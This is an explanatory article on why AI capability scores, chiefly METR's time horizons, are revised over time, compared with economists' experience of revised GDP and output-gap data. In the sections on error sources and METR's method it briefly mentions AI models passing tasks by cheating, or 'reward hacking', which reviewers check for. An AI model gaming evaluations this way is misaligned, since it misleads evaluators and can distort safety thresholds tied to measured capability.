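# Tracking AI capability trends when measurement methods keep getting revised

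## Why past AI capability scores change

Researchers track AI progress by giving successive models the same tests and plotting each model's score against its release date. The scores are statistical estimates, like gross domestic product. Their publishers recompute them when the tests, data or formulas change, which can change the score of a model released years ago.

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, corrected a statistical mistake in its "time horizon", one of the best-known measures of AI capability over time. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so the measured pace of progress fell although no model had changed.

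### From a benchmark to a capability series

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It may have thousands of multiple-choice questions, usually scored by the share answered correctly, or a few dozen programming projects that software checks. A single score means little by itself, but a difference between two models' scores on the same tasks under the same conditions is evidence that their abilities differ. A capability series is a set of scores for many successive models on one scale, ordered by release date.

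Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began METR's series with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from choices that take a person one second to projects that take around 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and had 13 models from 2019 to 2025 attempt them. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against human completion time. The model's time horizon is the completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

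### Saturation

A test loses its value for tracking progress once the best models all score near the top. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell the models apart reliably and are near the highest the test seems to allow. If the top models cluster at a low score, the paper calls it stagnation, because a better model may still widen the gaps between scores.

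To put a number on the bunching they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, as fractions, on a test with n questions:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, so R compares the gap with the noise. The index equals 1 when the top five tie and falls towards 0 as they separate. On a test of 10,000 questions, scores of 92% and 91% give an index of 0.94, while 92% and 80% give 0.002. Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher.

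That count deserves less weight than it usually gets. The formula uses √n to keep very large tests from dominating the results, but this choice is a judgement call. Replacing √n with n lowers the result for the example of 92% and 91% from 0.94 to about 0.002. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little (a correlation of 0.92). In their regression, older and smaller benchmarks were fairly consistently more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

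*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) defines saturation differently, counting a benchmark as saturated if the gap between the best and the median model is under 5% of the score range. By this definition, a benchmark can count as unsaturated even when it no longer distinguishes the best models from one another, because weak models keep the median low.

Developers respond by moving on to harder tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) documents this for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects on which several leading models now score above 90. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report an MMLU score, and recent reports favour newer tests such as GPQA Diamond. (A developer may also drop a test because it is expensive or unflattering, so a missing score does not prove saturation.)

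Replacing old benchmarks with new ones keeps the tests informative, but it breaks the series because the old models were never tested on the new benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues give this as a reason for inventing the time horizon, since separate benchmarks gave no meaningful way to compare GPT-2 with a model as strong as o1. The research group Epoch AI instead combines 41 benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the models that were tested on more than one of them, a procedure called linking.

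Neither method removes the need for new tests. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains, and models caught up with them. In May 2026 METR warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the series, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next big update. The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

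Saturation also makes revisions larger. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model nears the limit of the task suite, few tasks remain to constrain the curve, so the analyst's choices affect the estimate more. The newest point on the chart, which tends to get the most attention, is therefore often the one most likely to change.

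### Reading a table of vintages

Economists have worked with revised figures for decades and have terms for them. Croushore and Stark (2001) call the data as they stood on a particular date a "vintage", and a collection of vintages a "real-time data set". *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) describes such a data set for US statistics. Its vintage for 15 November 1965 contains the data an analyst could have had on that day, going back to 1947 for most variables.

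The same layout works for AI models. The invented numbers below are time horizons, in hours, for four models as one publisher might have reported them on four dates.

| Model (release date) | Published Feb 2025 | Published Aug 2025 | Published Feb 2026 | Published Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Jan 2025) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B (Jul 2025) | – | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C (Jan 2026) | – | – | 5.0 | 4.0 |
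| D (Jul 2026) | – | – | – | 8.0 |

Each column is a vintage. The last column, normally the only one shown in a chart of the trend, has the horizon doubling every six months. Clements and Galvão (2018) point out that the latest vintage of economic data mixes values of different maturity, which complicates forecasting. The same problem applies here, because Model A's 1.0 has already been revised while Model D's 8.0 is new.

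Each row of the table shows one model's history. The only revisions are to model A, from 1.2 to 1.0, and model C, from 5.0 to 4.0.

The diagonal (1.2, 2.0, 5.0, 8.0) holds the scores first reported when each model came out. Nobody who looked at the chart in February 2026 saw 1.2, 2.0 and 5.0 together, because the publisher had already lowered A's score by the time C appeared at 5.0. Reconstructing what an analyst could have concluded that month therefore requires the whole February 2026 column. Economists also ask whether a revision adds new information ("news") or removes measurement error ("noise"), because a forecaster can partly predict noise revisions from the earlier value.

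### Where revisions come from

**New results for an old model.** Testers may rerun an old model on the same tests or give it a test it had not taken. Reruns can change a score because agents are inconsistent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More runs would mainly sharpen the estimate on the mixed tasks. In a linked index, a new result for one model can also change other models' scores, because it changes the estimated difficulty of a benchmark. Adding a new model can therefore change old scores too. The time-horizon calculation METR describes avoids this because it fits each model separately.

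**Evaluators correct errors.** A task may be broken, a model may have passed by cheating, or the analysis code may contain a mistake, like the one METR corrected in March 2026.

**A new statistical model.** Scores can change because someone prefers a different assumption, even when the data and code had no errors. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AIs was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. The new horizons also did better on held-out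 data, which is a decent reason to prefer them.

**Added or removed tasks.** A publisher can keep its method but change the task suite, as METR did with version 1.1 of its time horizon. Even a few tasks can change a model's score substantially. When METR excluded the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that contributes five tasks to the suite.

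**Re-anchoring an index changes every score at once.** An index like the ECI has no natural unit, so its publisher sets the scale by fixing the scores of chosen anchor models. If the publisher switches anchors and each new score is a + b × the old score, progress in points per year is multiplied by b, but the ratio of one year's progress to another's stays the same.

Time horizons have a natural unit, but an error shared by all the human times would still rescale every horizon. In METR's formula, success depends on the horizon h and the human time t only through log h − log t, so if people needed twice as long for every task, every horizon would double and the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3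 in either direction, whereas the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. These results are reassuring about the trend, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If it did, the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time.

### What does not count as a revision

Adding a new model to the table may well shift the trend line, but it does not by itself change the scores already recorded.

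Retesting an old model with better tools can change its score. Before the main test, METR works on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. It gives the model a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools and manages the model's step-by-step work. It tries out scaffolds on a small development set of tasks and fixes spurious failures, then runs the main test within a limit on time and tokens (the units of text that a model processes). A year later, the same model might score higher with a better scaffold or a larger token limit. Both scores can be correct, because they describe different combinations of model and tools. The new result belongs in its own row, next to the old one. If the publisher overwrites the old score, readers can't tell whether it changed because the tools improved or because the measurement was corrected.

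Some score changes are hard to classify as either better elicitation or a corrected error. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* excluded benchmarks that ranked three models differently from HELM, an established set of evaluations. An inspection of the outputs showed that the models' failure to follow the answer format was driving the scores. A clearer prompt would probably raise such scores, but how to classify that increase depends on whether the test was meant to measure format-following.

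### Three uses that revisions affect

The first is extrapolation. In the invented table, an analyst in February 2026 sees that the horizon has grown fivefold in a year and projects about 11 hours by July. If model C's horizon is revised to 4.0 hours, the growth is fourfold and the same method gives 8 hours. Kwa and colleagues made this kind of projection from the real series, extending their trend to a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. Revisions to past scores can shift dates like these.

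Claims of acceleration are more sensitive to revision because they compare two growth rates, and the later rate rests on the newest values. In the February 2026 column, growth appears to speed up from a factor of 2.0 to 2.5, but in the column from six months later both factors are 2.0. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported METR's November 2026 estimate that progress on Anthropic's internal capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Later vintages could reduce such a figure.

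Revisions also affect safety policies, because many AI developers have committed to using measured capabilities to decide which safeguards their models need. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model's horizon reaches 4.5 hours. In February 2026, model C's horizon is estimated at 5.0 hours, so the developer adds them. In August, the estimate is revised to 4.0 hours, below the threshold. If the revision had instead raised the estimate from 4.0 to 5.0, the developer would have learned six months late that the safeguards were due.

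## What economists learned from revised statistics

Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, is the classic example of a statistic that changes after publication. The US government's Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate for a quarter about a month after the quarter ends. Some of the surveys it relies on are still incomplete, so its staff project the missing months. They publish two more estimates over the next two months. Each year they also revise the figures for the past few years using fuller surveys and tax records. About every five years they overhaul the whole series, which brings in data from economic censuses and may also change definitions.

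The BEA sharply revised its estimate of output for the fourth quarter of 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis. In January 2009 it estimated that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8%. Its estimate of the decline rose to 6.2% in February and 6.3% in March, fell to 5.4% that July, and then rose to 6.8% in July 2010 and 8.9% in July 2011. Congress passed a large stimulus package in mid-February 2009, when 3.8% was still the only official figure.

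Few quarters change that much, but ordinary revisions are large too. *The Nature of GNP Revisions*, a 1987 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, examines gross national product, a measure similar to GDP that was the US headline figure until the early 1990s. Between 1974 and 1984, the average revision to real growth, ignoring its sign, was 1.6 percentage points, while growth averaged 2.9%. In *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements*, Faust, Rogers and Wright (2000) say that revisions of more than one percentage point, at an annual rate, are common in all the G-7 economies.

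### The real-time data set

To study revisions, economists need the old figures in their original form, which are hard to recover. Publications often printed a revised number without the date it became available. Croushore and Stark spent about eight years assembling their real-time data set, which has one vintage for every quarter. Many students typed in the numbers, and to catch typing errors, they checked, for example, that the components of output added up to the total. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* continues the work. It offers the complete vintages and, for some variables, a separate file of first, second and third releases.

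Even growth averaged over five years depended on the vintage. Business investment grew by 5.7% a year in the first half of the 1990s according to the vintage of late 1995, but by only 2.7% according to the vintage of August 1999. Much of the difference came from a change of method. Until 1996 the BEA valued each year's output at the prices of a single base year, at that time 1987. Computers had become far cheaper since 1987, so the old prices gave the boom in computer purchases too much weight. The BEA then switched to chain weighting, which keeps updating the prices used as weights. Evaluators can similarly change the measured growth in AI capability by reweighting the tasks in a suite.

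Revisions do not spoil every use of the data. Croushore and Stark fitted a simple forecasting equation for output growth, once on the real-time vintages and once on the 1999 vintage. The typical forecast error was 2.38 points with the real-time vintages and 2.40 with the 1999 vintage, although the two sets of forecasts differed noticeably in some periods, such as 1976. But in a later paper, *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, Stark and Croushore (2002) found that forecast errors can look deceptively small when the analyst uses the latest data.

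### News and noise

A large revision may mean that the first figure was produced carelessly, or that it was the best possible estimate and unexpected information arrived later. *News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) showed how to distinguish these cases statistically. Let p be the first release, f a later value and r = f − p the revision.

In the noise model the first release is the later value plus a measurement error e, which is unrelated to f:

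p = f + e, so r = −e

Var(p) = Var(f) + Var(e)

Cov(r, p) = −Var(e)

If a first release is the later value plus random error, first releases vary more than later values. A high first release probably includes a positive error, so revisions will tend to lower it.

In the news model the first release is an efficient forecast, meaning that it already uses all the information available. The later value adds a surprise v, which is unrelated to p:

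f = p + v, so r = v

Var(f) = Var(p) + Var(v)

Cov(r, p) = 0

Here the first releases vary less than the revised figures, since a good forecast leaves out what nobody could have foreseen. Knowing the first release does not help anyone predict the revision.

To test which model fits, an analyst collects many pairs of first and later values and fits the regression

r = a + bp + u

where u is whatever the line fails to explain. The slope b equals Cov(r, p) / Var(p). Under the news model both a and b should be zero. Under the noise model b is −Var(e) / [Var(f) + Var(e)], so its size is the share of the variance in first releases that is noise. If the error averages zero, a comes out at −b times the mean of p.

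The invented growth rates below, in percent, illustrate both cases. The news columns contain the same numbers as the noise columns, with the first and later values swapped.

| Quarter | Noise: p | Noise: f | Noise: r | News: p | News: f | News: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 5 | +1 |

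Every revision is one point up or down, and revisions average zero in both cases. In the noise columns, the variance of p is 2 and the covariance of r with p is −1, so b = −0.5 and a = 1.5. After a first release of 5%, the expected revision is 1.5 − 0.5 × 5 = −1, which makes the forecast 4%. In the news columns, the covariance is zero, so a and b are zero and the best forecast of the later value is the first release.

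Mankiw and Shapiro applied these tests to US growth from 1976 to 1982. They compared estimates made between 15 days before and 75 days after the end of each quarter with the values as of February 1985. The standard deviation of real growth rose from 3.8 percentage points in the earliest estimates to 4.6 in the final ones, as the news model implies. None of the revisions was significantly correlated with an earlier estimate. When they regressed the total revision to real growth on the estimate published 15 days after the quarter, the slope was −0.01. Treasury bill rates and stock returns did not predict the revisions either. The revisions could still be very large. If the estimate published 15 days after the quarter showed no growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would be above 2%.

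The evidence for pure news is weaker than it looks because it covers only 28 quarters. The standard error of that slope is about 0.1, so the data could not rule out that noise made up as much as a fifth of the variance of the early estimates. Mankiw and Shapiro warned that the small sample limited the power of their tests. When they started the sample in 1968, some revisions were predictable, which they suspected was due to the corrections for changed definitions.

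*Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved* (Aruoba 2008) reached a much less favorable conclusion about the major US macroeconomic series. The revisions did not average zero, so the first announcements were biased. The revisions were also large relative to the variables themselves, and predictable from information available at the time of the announcement. An earlier working paper version adds that professional forecasters ignored this predictability.

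News and noise are extremes, and a real revision can contain both. The mixture depends partly on how the publisher produces its figures. Before releasing a GNP figure, BEA staff met to judge and adjust it, which may be why it behaved like a forecast. Mankiw and Shapiro contrast it with the Federal Reserve's early money supply figures, which behaved like noisy measurements. They suggest that the Federal Reserve avoided using its judgement because it also controlled the money supply.

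AI capability scores probably resemble the money supply figures more closely. If a new model does well partly through luck, and the evaluator publishes the formula's output without adjusting it towards what earlier models would suggest, part of a surprising jump should disappear when someone measures the model again. The regression above would test this prediction.

### Interest-rate advice from the data of the day

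Whether revisions matter depends on the decision. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, examined a formula that the economist John Taylor had proposed in 1993 for the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers:

R = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y

R is the recommended rate, π is inflation over the past year, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below the level the economy can sustain. With inflation at 3% and output 2% below that level, the recommended rate is 4.5%. The rule had become famous because it seemed to match what the Federal Reserve had done since 1987.

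Taylor had shown this with revised data, which no official could have had at the time. Orphanides instead used the confidential forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepared in the middle of each quarter from 1987 to 1992, and calculated the interest rate that the rule would have recommended then. It was on average 0.96 points lower than the rate calculated from the data of late 1994, and 1.99 points lower in one quarter. Inflation was on average 0.30 points higher in the later data, which adds 0.45 points to the recommended rate. The average output gap was also higher, at −0.23% instead of −1.25%, which adds another 0.51 points.

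The difference between the two versions of the advice also varied a lot. Its standard deviation was 0.58 points, slightly more than the 0.54 points for the quarterly change in the funds rate. Predicting no change in the rate would have been more accurate than applying the rule to the best information available at the time.

Revised data can also make a past decision look like the opposite of what it was. Some observers thought that the Federal Reserve had held rates below the level implied by the rule in 1992 to help an economy struggling with financial "headwinds". With real-time data, the funds rate was above that level throughout the year, because the recovery looked much weaker then than it did after several revisions.

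The same problem affects attempts to infer a policy from past behaviour. Orphanides estimated how strongly the funds rate had responded to current inflation and got a coefficient of 1.57 with revised data but 0.79 with real-time data. Taken literally, the lower figure would mean that policy was too weak to keep inflation stable. Orphanides thought it more likely that officials had responded to forecasts than to current conditions. When he used the staff's real-time forecasts of inflation four quarters ahead, the coefficient was 1.83. Revised data hid this pattern because, with those data, forward-looking equations fitted worse than the one based on current conditions. The exact coefficients are not very reliable, since the sample covers only 24 quarters, but Orphanides drew the same general conclusion in the published article (2001).

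### The output gap at the end of the sample

The output gap is especially troublesome because nobody observes sustainable output directly. Economists usually estimate it by fitting a trend to past output and treating the difference as the gap. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, asked how well this works for the latest quarter. They applied eight ways of estimating the trend to US data from 1966 to 1997 and produced three versions of the gap with each:

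- The real-time gap for a quarter uses the vintage available in that quarter.
- The quasi-real gap uses the vintage of early 2000, but cuts it off at that quarter.
- The final gap uses the whole vintage of early 2000.

The real-time and quasi-real gaps cover the same quarters, so any difference between them comes from revisions to the output data. The difference between the quasi-real and final gaps comes from adding data from later years and re-estimating the trend with it.

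| Method | Final gap: standard deviation | Total revision: typical size | Data revisions alone: typical size | Real-time gap has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.87 | 5.12 | 1.44 | 49% |
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 2.58 | 1.78 | 1.10 | 22% |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter (a smooth curve) | 1.65 | 1.83 | 0.66 | 41% |
| Watson model | 2.37 | 2.78 | 1.19 | 42% |
| Kuttner model (Watson plus inflation) | 3.63 | 3.97 | 1.14 | 49% |

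The output gap and its revisions are measured in percentage points of output, and "typical size" means the root mean square. In six of the eight methods, the typical size of the revisions exceeded the standard deviation of the final gap. For the straight-line trend and the Kuttner model, the real-time gap had the opposite sign from the final gap about half the time, which is no better than chance. The revisions were also persistent, so if an estimate was too low one quarter, the next quarter's was usually too low as well.

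Revisions to the output data explain only a minor part of these errors for most methods, though one model with unstable estimates, by Gerlach and Smets, is an exception. The larger problem is that estimates at the end of the sample can't draw on later data. Suppose output rises 3% above its previous trend. If it stays there, sustainable output has probably risen, but if it falls back, the rise was a temporary boom. Only later quarters can show which, so perfect output data would not have removed the uncertainty. The errors were also bad around the peaks of business cycles, when policymakers most needed an answer. At those peaks, the smooth curve put the gap 2.4 points too low on average.

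More elaborate models of the output gap did not help. The Kuttner model adds inflation, which should help show whether the economy is overheating, but its revisions were larger than those of the simpler Watson model. It has more parameters, and their estimates changed as data accumulated. Federal Reserve staff, who could use judgement as well as formulas, did no better. Their estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s had a typical revision of 2.84 points, while the gap itself had a standard deviation of 2.44.

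One reply is that critics should judge the whole range of uncertainty around an estimate, not only its central value. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues that an inaccurate central estimate can still be informative if the eventual value falls within the forecaster's range. This is reasonable, but only if the range reflects how large the revisions are. In the Watson model, the average standard error for the revisions was 1.88 points, but the typical revision was 2.79. In the Kuttner model, the figures were 1.32 and 3.98. Two other models had ranges wide enough to cover their revisions, but with ranges that wide, their estimated gaps were almost never distinguishable from zero.

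This result is about gaps from a trend. It applies when someone asks whether the newest AI models are above the trend or whether the trend has become steeper, but not directly to the scores of individual models. Two or three strong releases in a row look much the same at first whether they are a lucky run or the start of faster progress.

### Forecasting with a redefined index

For some series, using today's data cut off at an earlier date instead of old vintages is badly misleading, even though Orphanides and van Norden's quasi-real estimates came fairly close to their real-time ones. One example is the composite index of leading economic indicators, which combines several series that tend to turn before the economy does, such as building permits and stock prices. Its publishers revised the underlying data, and from time to time they also replaced components and changed the weights.

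Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested whether the index helped to predict economic activity. Earlier evaluations had either fitted an equation to the whole history and looked at its errors, or fitted it to the early part and tested it on the rest. Both used the revised index, so even the tests on later data relied on values that forecasters didn't have at the time. Diebold and Rudebusch instead used the values available at each date. For related work, they had compiled every preliminary, revised and final value since the index began in 1968, more than 70,000 numbers.

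According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim's summary, the index predicted industrial production when tested on the revised history but failed to do so in real time. Cutting off the revised index at 1970 removes the numbers for later years, but the people who chose its components had seen those years. If they dropped a component because it missed the 1973 recession, the revised index for 1970 already uses information from 1973.

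Forecasters can make the same mistake with capability series. An evaluator might remove tasks on which scores have not kept pace with other signs of progress, rescore all the old models, and cut the results off at 2024. The remaining scores may predict the performance of 2026 models very well, but no forecaster in 2024 could have used them, because nobody had the revised task suite then.

Leading indicators can still perform well in real time. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) found that the leading index helped predict industrial production one to six months ahead between 1989 and 2009. It also criticised the popular shortcut of combining real-time values of the index with final values of industrial production, since no forecaster ever had that mix of data. The earlier failure is therefore little evidence about whether leading indicators can work, but it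 does show the importance of testing them on the data forecasters had at the time.

### Where the analogy breaks down

**A new task suite can change what is being measured.** Most later estimates of output in the fourth quarter of 2008 use fuller records of the same events. Economists sometimes change what they measure, as when the US moved its headline figure from GNP to GDP. Mankiw and Shapiro kept such changes out of their tests by using figures that the BEA had put on consistent definitions. AI evaluators routinely change what they measure to keep up with better models. If an evaluator adds open-ended research to a suite of software tasks, the old and new scores may both be accurate but measure different abilities.

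The news and noise test can't distinguish a change in what is measured from measurement error. Suppose that four models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on an old suite and 1, 2, 2 and 4 hours on a new one, with no measurement error in either. Counted in doublings from 1 hour, the first releases are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the revisions are 0, 0, −1 and −1. Regressing the revisions on the first releases gives a slope of b = −0.4, so an analyst would conclude that 40% of the variance in the first releases was noise when none of it was.

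**There may be no final value.** The regression needs a later value f that is better than the first. Even economists have no perfect choice for f. To judge forecasts, Croushore and Stark considered the value one year later, the last value before a comprehensive revision, and the latest available value. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, but at least the first few years of revisions draw on fuller tax records and censuses, which should bring the estimates closer to the truth. AI evaluators have no comparable source of better data that arrives years after a model's release. They may never retest an old model, or may change its score only because a new suite replaced the old one. The last score before a change of suite is probably the best substitute for a final value, since it at least measures the same thing as the first score.

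AI evaluators have an advantage over economists because they can give a model the same tasks again and measure the noise directly, while economists cannot rerun the fourth quarter of 2008. Evaluators lose this advantage if the developer withdraws the model.

**A capability series has few points, and they are not independent.** A correlation between first releases and revisions is significant at the usual 5% level only if it reaches about 0.17 with the 128 quarters that Orphanides and van Norden had, 0.37 with Mankiw and Shapiro's 28, or 0.58 with 12 AI models. In the noise model, the square of this correlation is the share of the variance in first releases that comes from noise. With 12 models, noise would have to make up about a third of that variance before the test was likely to detect it.

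Capability scores also rise steeply over time, which makes the variance of p very large and pushes b towards zero even when the measurements are poor. Mankiw and Shapiro avoided the equivalent problem by using growth rates instead of levels, and an analyst of AI scores would have to use something like each model's distance from the trend. That still doesn't account for revisions that affect many models at once. METR's correction of March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models most. In the raw scores, it would look like noise spread over a dozen models, although it came from a single mistake in the analysis.

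## How METR's time horizon estimates have been revised

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon of leading models was doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, the reported doubling time was about 3.6 months. Only part of that change is strictly a revision. Over that period, METR measured newer models, replaced tasks and corrected a mistake, and people began to fit the trend to recent models only. Separating the effects of these changes requires some knowledge of how METR estimates a time horizon.

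### From human times to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a revised version of METR's original paper, uses this average because human times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The paper draws on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 of the 169 tasks there was no usable time, so a researcher estimated the length.

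Counting only successful attempts makes hard tasks seem shorter than they are, because slow people are more likely to give up. On the longer tasks in the original suite, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises the models' estimated time horizons by 28 to 47%. This correction may be too large, because METR's pay scheme rewarded people for giving up quickly and moving on to another task.

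The times also depend on who does the task. On issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a skilled newcomer two hours.

Each AI model attempts each task several times (about eight in the original study, six in METR's later procedure), and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes for "reward hacking", which means getting the score without doing the task. METR then fits this curve to each model's results:

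p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, p is the predicted chance of success, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which follows from the same two numbers. With natural logarithms, the curve becomes

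p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Setting p = 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, so

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. These two horizons give β = ln 4 / ln(719/70), or about 0.6. With β = 1, its 80% horizon would have been three hours.

A slope of 0.6 is shallow, so predicted success falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 98% on one-minute tasks to 91% on 15-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. Nearly all the evidence about this model therefore comes from tasks shorter than its horizon.

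To find h and β, METR maximises a weighted log-likelihood:

Σ w[S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

S is the share of attempts that succeeded on a task, and w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the task's family (a group of similar tasks). The weights stop large families from dominating, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. According to METR, dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

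The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap, which simulates the chance involved in choosing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues drew task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks, and refit the curve. They repeated this 10,000 times. Resampling whole tasks matters because repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. Fithian calculated that if they were independent, all attempts would have the same outcome for about 60% of AI-task pairs, but the actual share was 83%.

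METR's bootstrap treats the shape of the curve and the human times as known. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times, the intervals became 14% wider.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates. The models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of two-hour tasks raises many horizons together. This is why Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon.

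### The dated record

| Vintage | Main change | Reported doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First series, with 170 tasks | 212 days since 2019 (95% interval 171–249); 104 days for 2024 models |
| Revised paper | OpenAI's o3 added, almost the same tasks | 207 days since 2019 (166–240); 143 days for 2024 models |
| 29 January 2026 | Version 1.1, with 228 tasks | About four months for recent models |
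| 3 March 2026 | Statistical mistake corrected | Slightly longer, as the newest horizons fell by up to 20% |
| 8 May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview added, with a warning about values above 16 hours | – |
| 20 November 2026 | Much longer tasks added | About 3.6 months |

The figures for version 1.1 and for November 2026 come from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

Even before METR published its trend, the estimated doubling time varied with the models included. In exploratory work, METR measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks of a minute or longer. The models' time horizons doubled about every six months, but restricting the data to 2024 models gave about three months. METR decided that neither figure was a sound basis for extrapolation. It wrote 66 tasks lasting one to 30 seconds so that it could also measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, which extended the series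 back to 2019. The published doubling time of seven months therefore depends on the decision to include these older models.

The estimated doubling time depends on the starting date. The original data gave 212 days for the whole period but 104 days for 2024 models, so switching from the full period to recent models could reduce the estimate from seven months to three and a half with no change in the scores. Comparing the 2025 estimate of seven months with version 1.1's four months mixes this choice of starting date with real revisions, and I expect the choice to account for much of the difference.

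The revised paper shows the effect of newly added models most clearly, because it used almost the same tasks as the original. It added o3, which lay well above the long-run trend, yet the doubling time since 2019 fell only from 212 to 207 days. The doubling time for 2024 models rose from 104 to 143 days. That rise must come from a different selection of 2024 models or changes to their scores, because o3 is a 2025 model and the tasks barely changed. Either could be enough, since there are so few models in one year.

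METR's capacity also affects which models join the series. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had no time horizon estimate for.

**Re-estimated models.** In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded METR's horizons as 92 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for the new GPT-5. The revised paper puts o3 at 110 minutes. Comparing that revised figure with GPT-5's August figure shows a 25% improvement between the two models, while using the August figures for both shows 49%.

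OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 before METR could test them, so METR tested the closest available models and plotted them at the original models' release dates. GPT-2 could not run in METR's agent software, so METR gave it zeros on all the longer tasks. Removing those zeros made a negligible difference. When METR compared different curves on version 1.1 in March 2026, it used 20 models, the oldest of which was GPT-4. A trend through those models leaves out the slower growth from 2019 to 2022.

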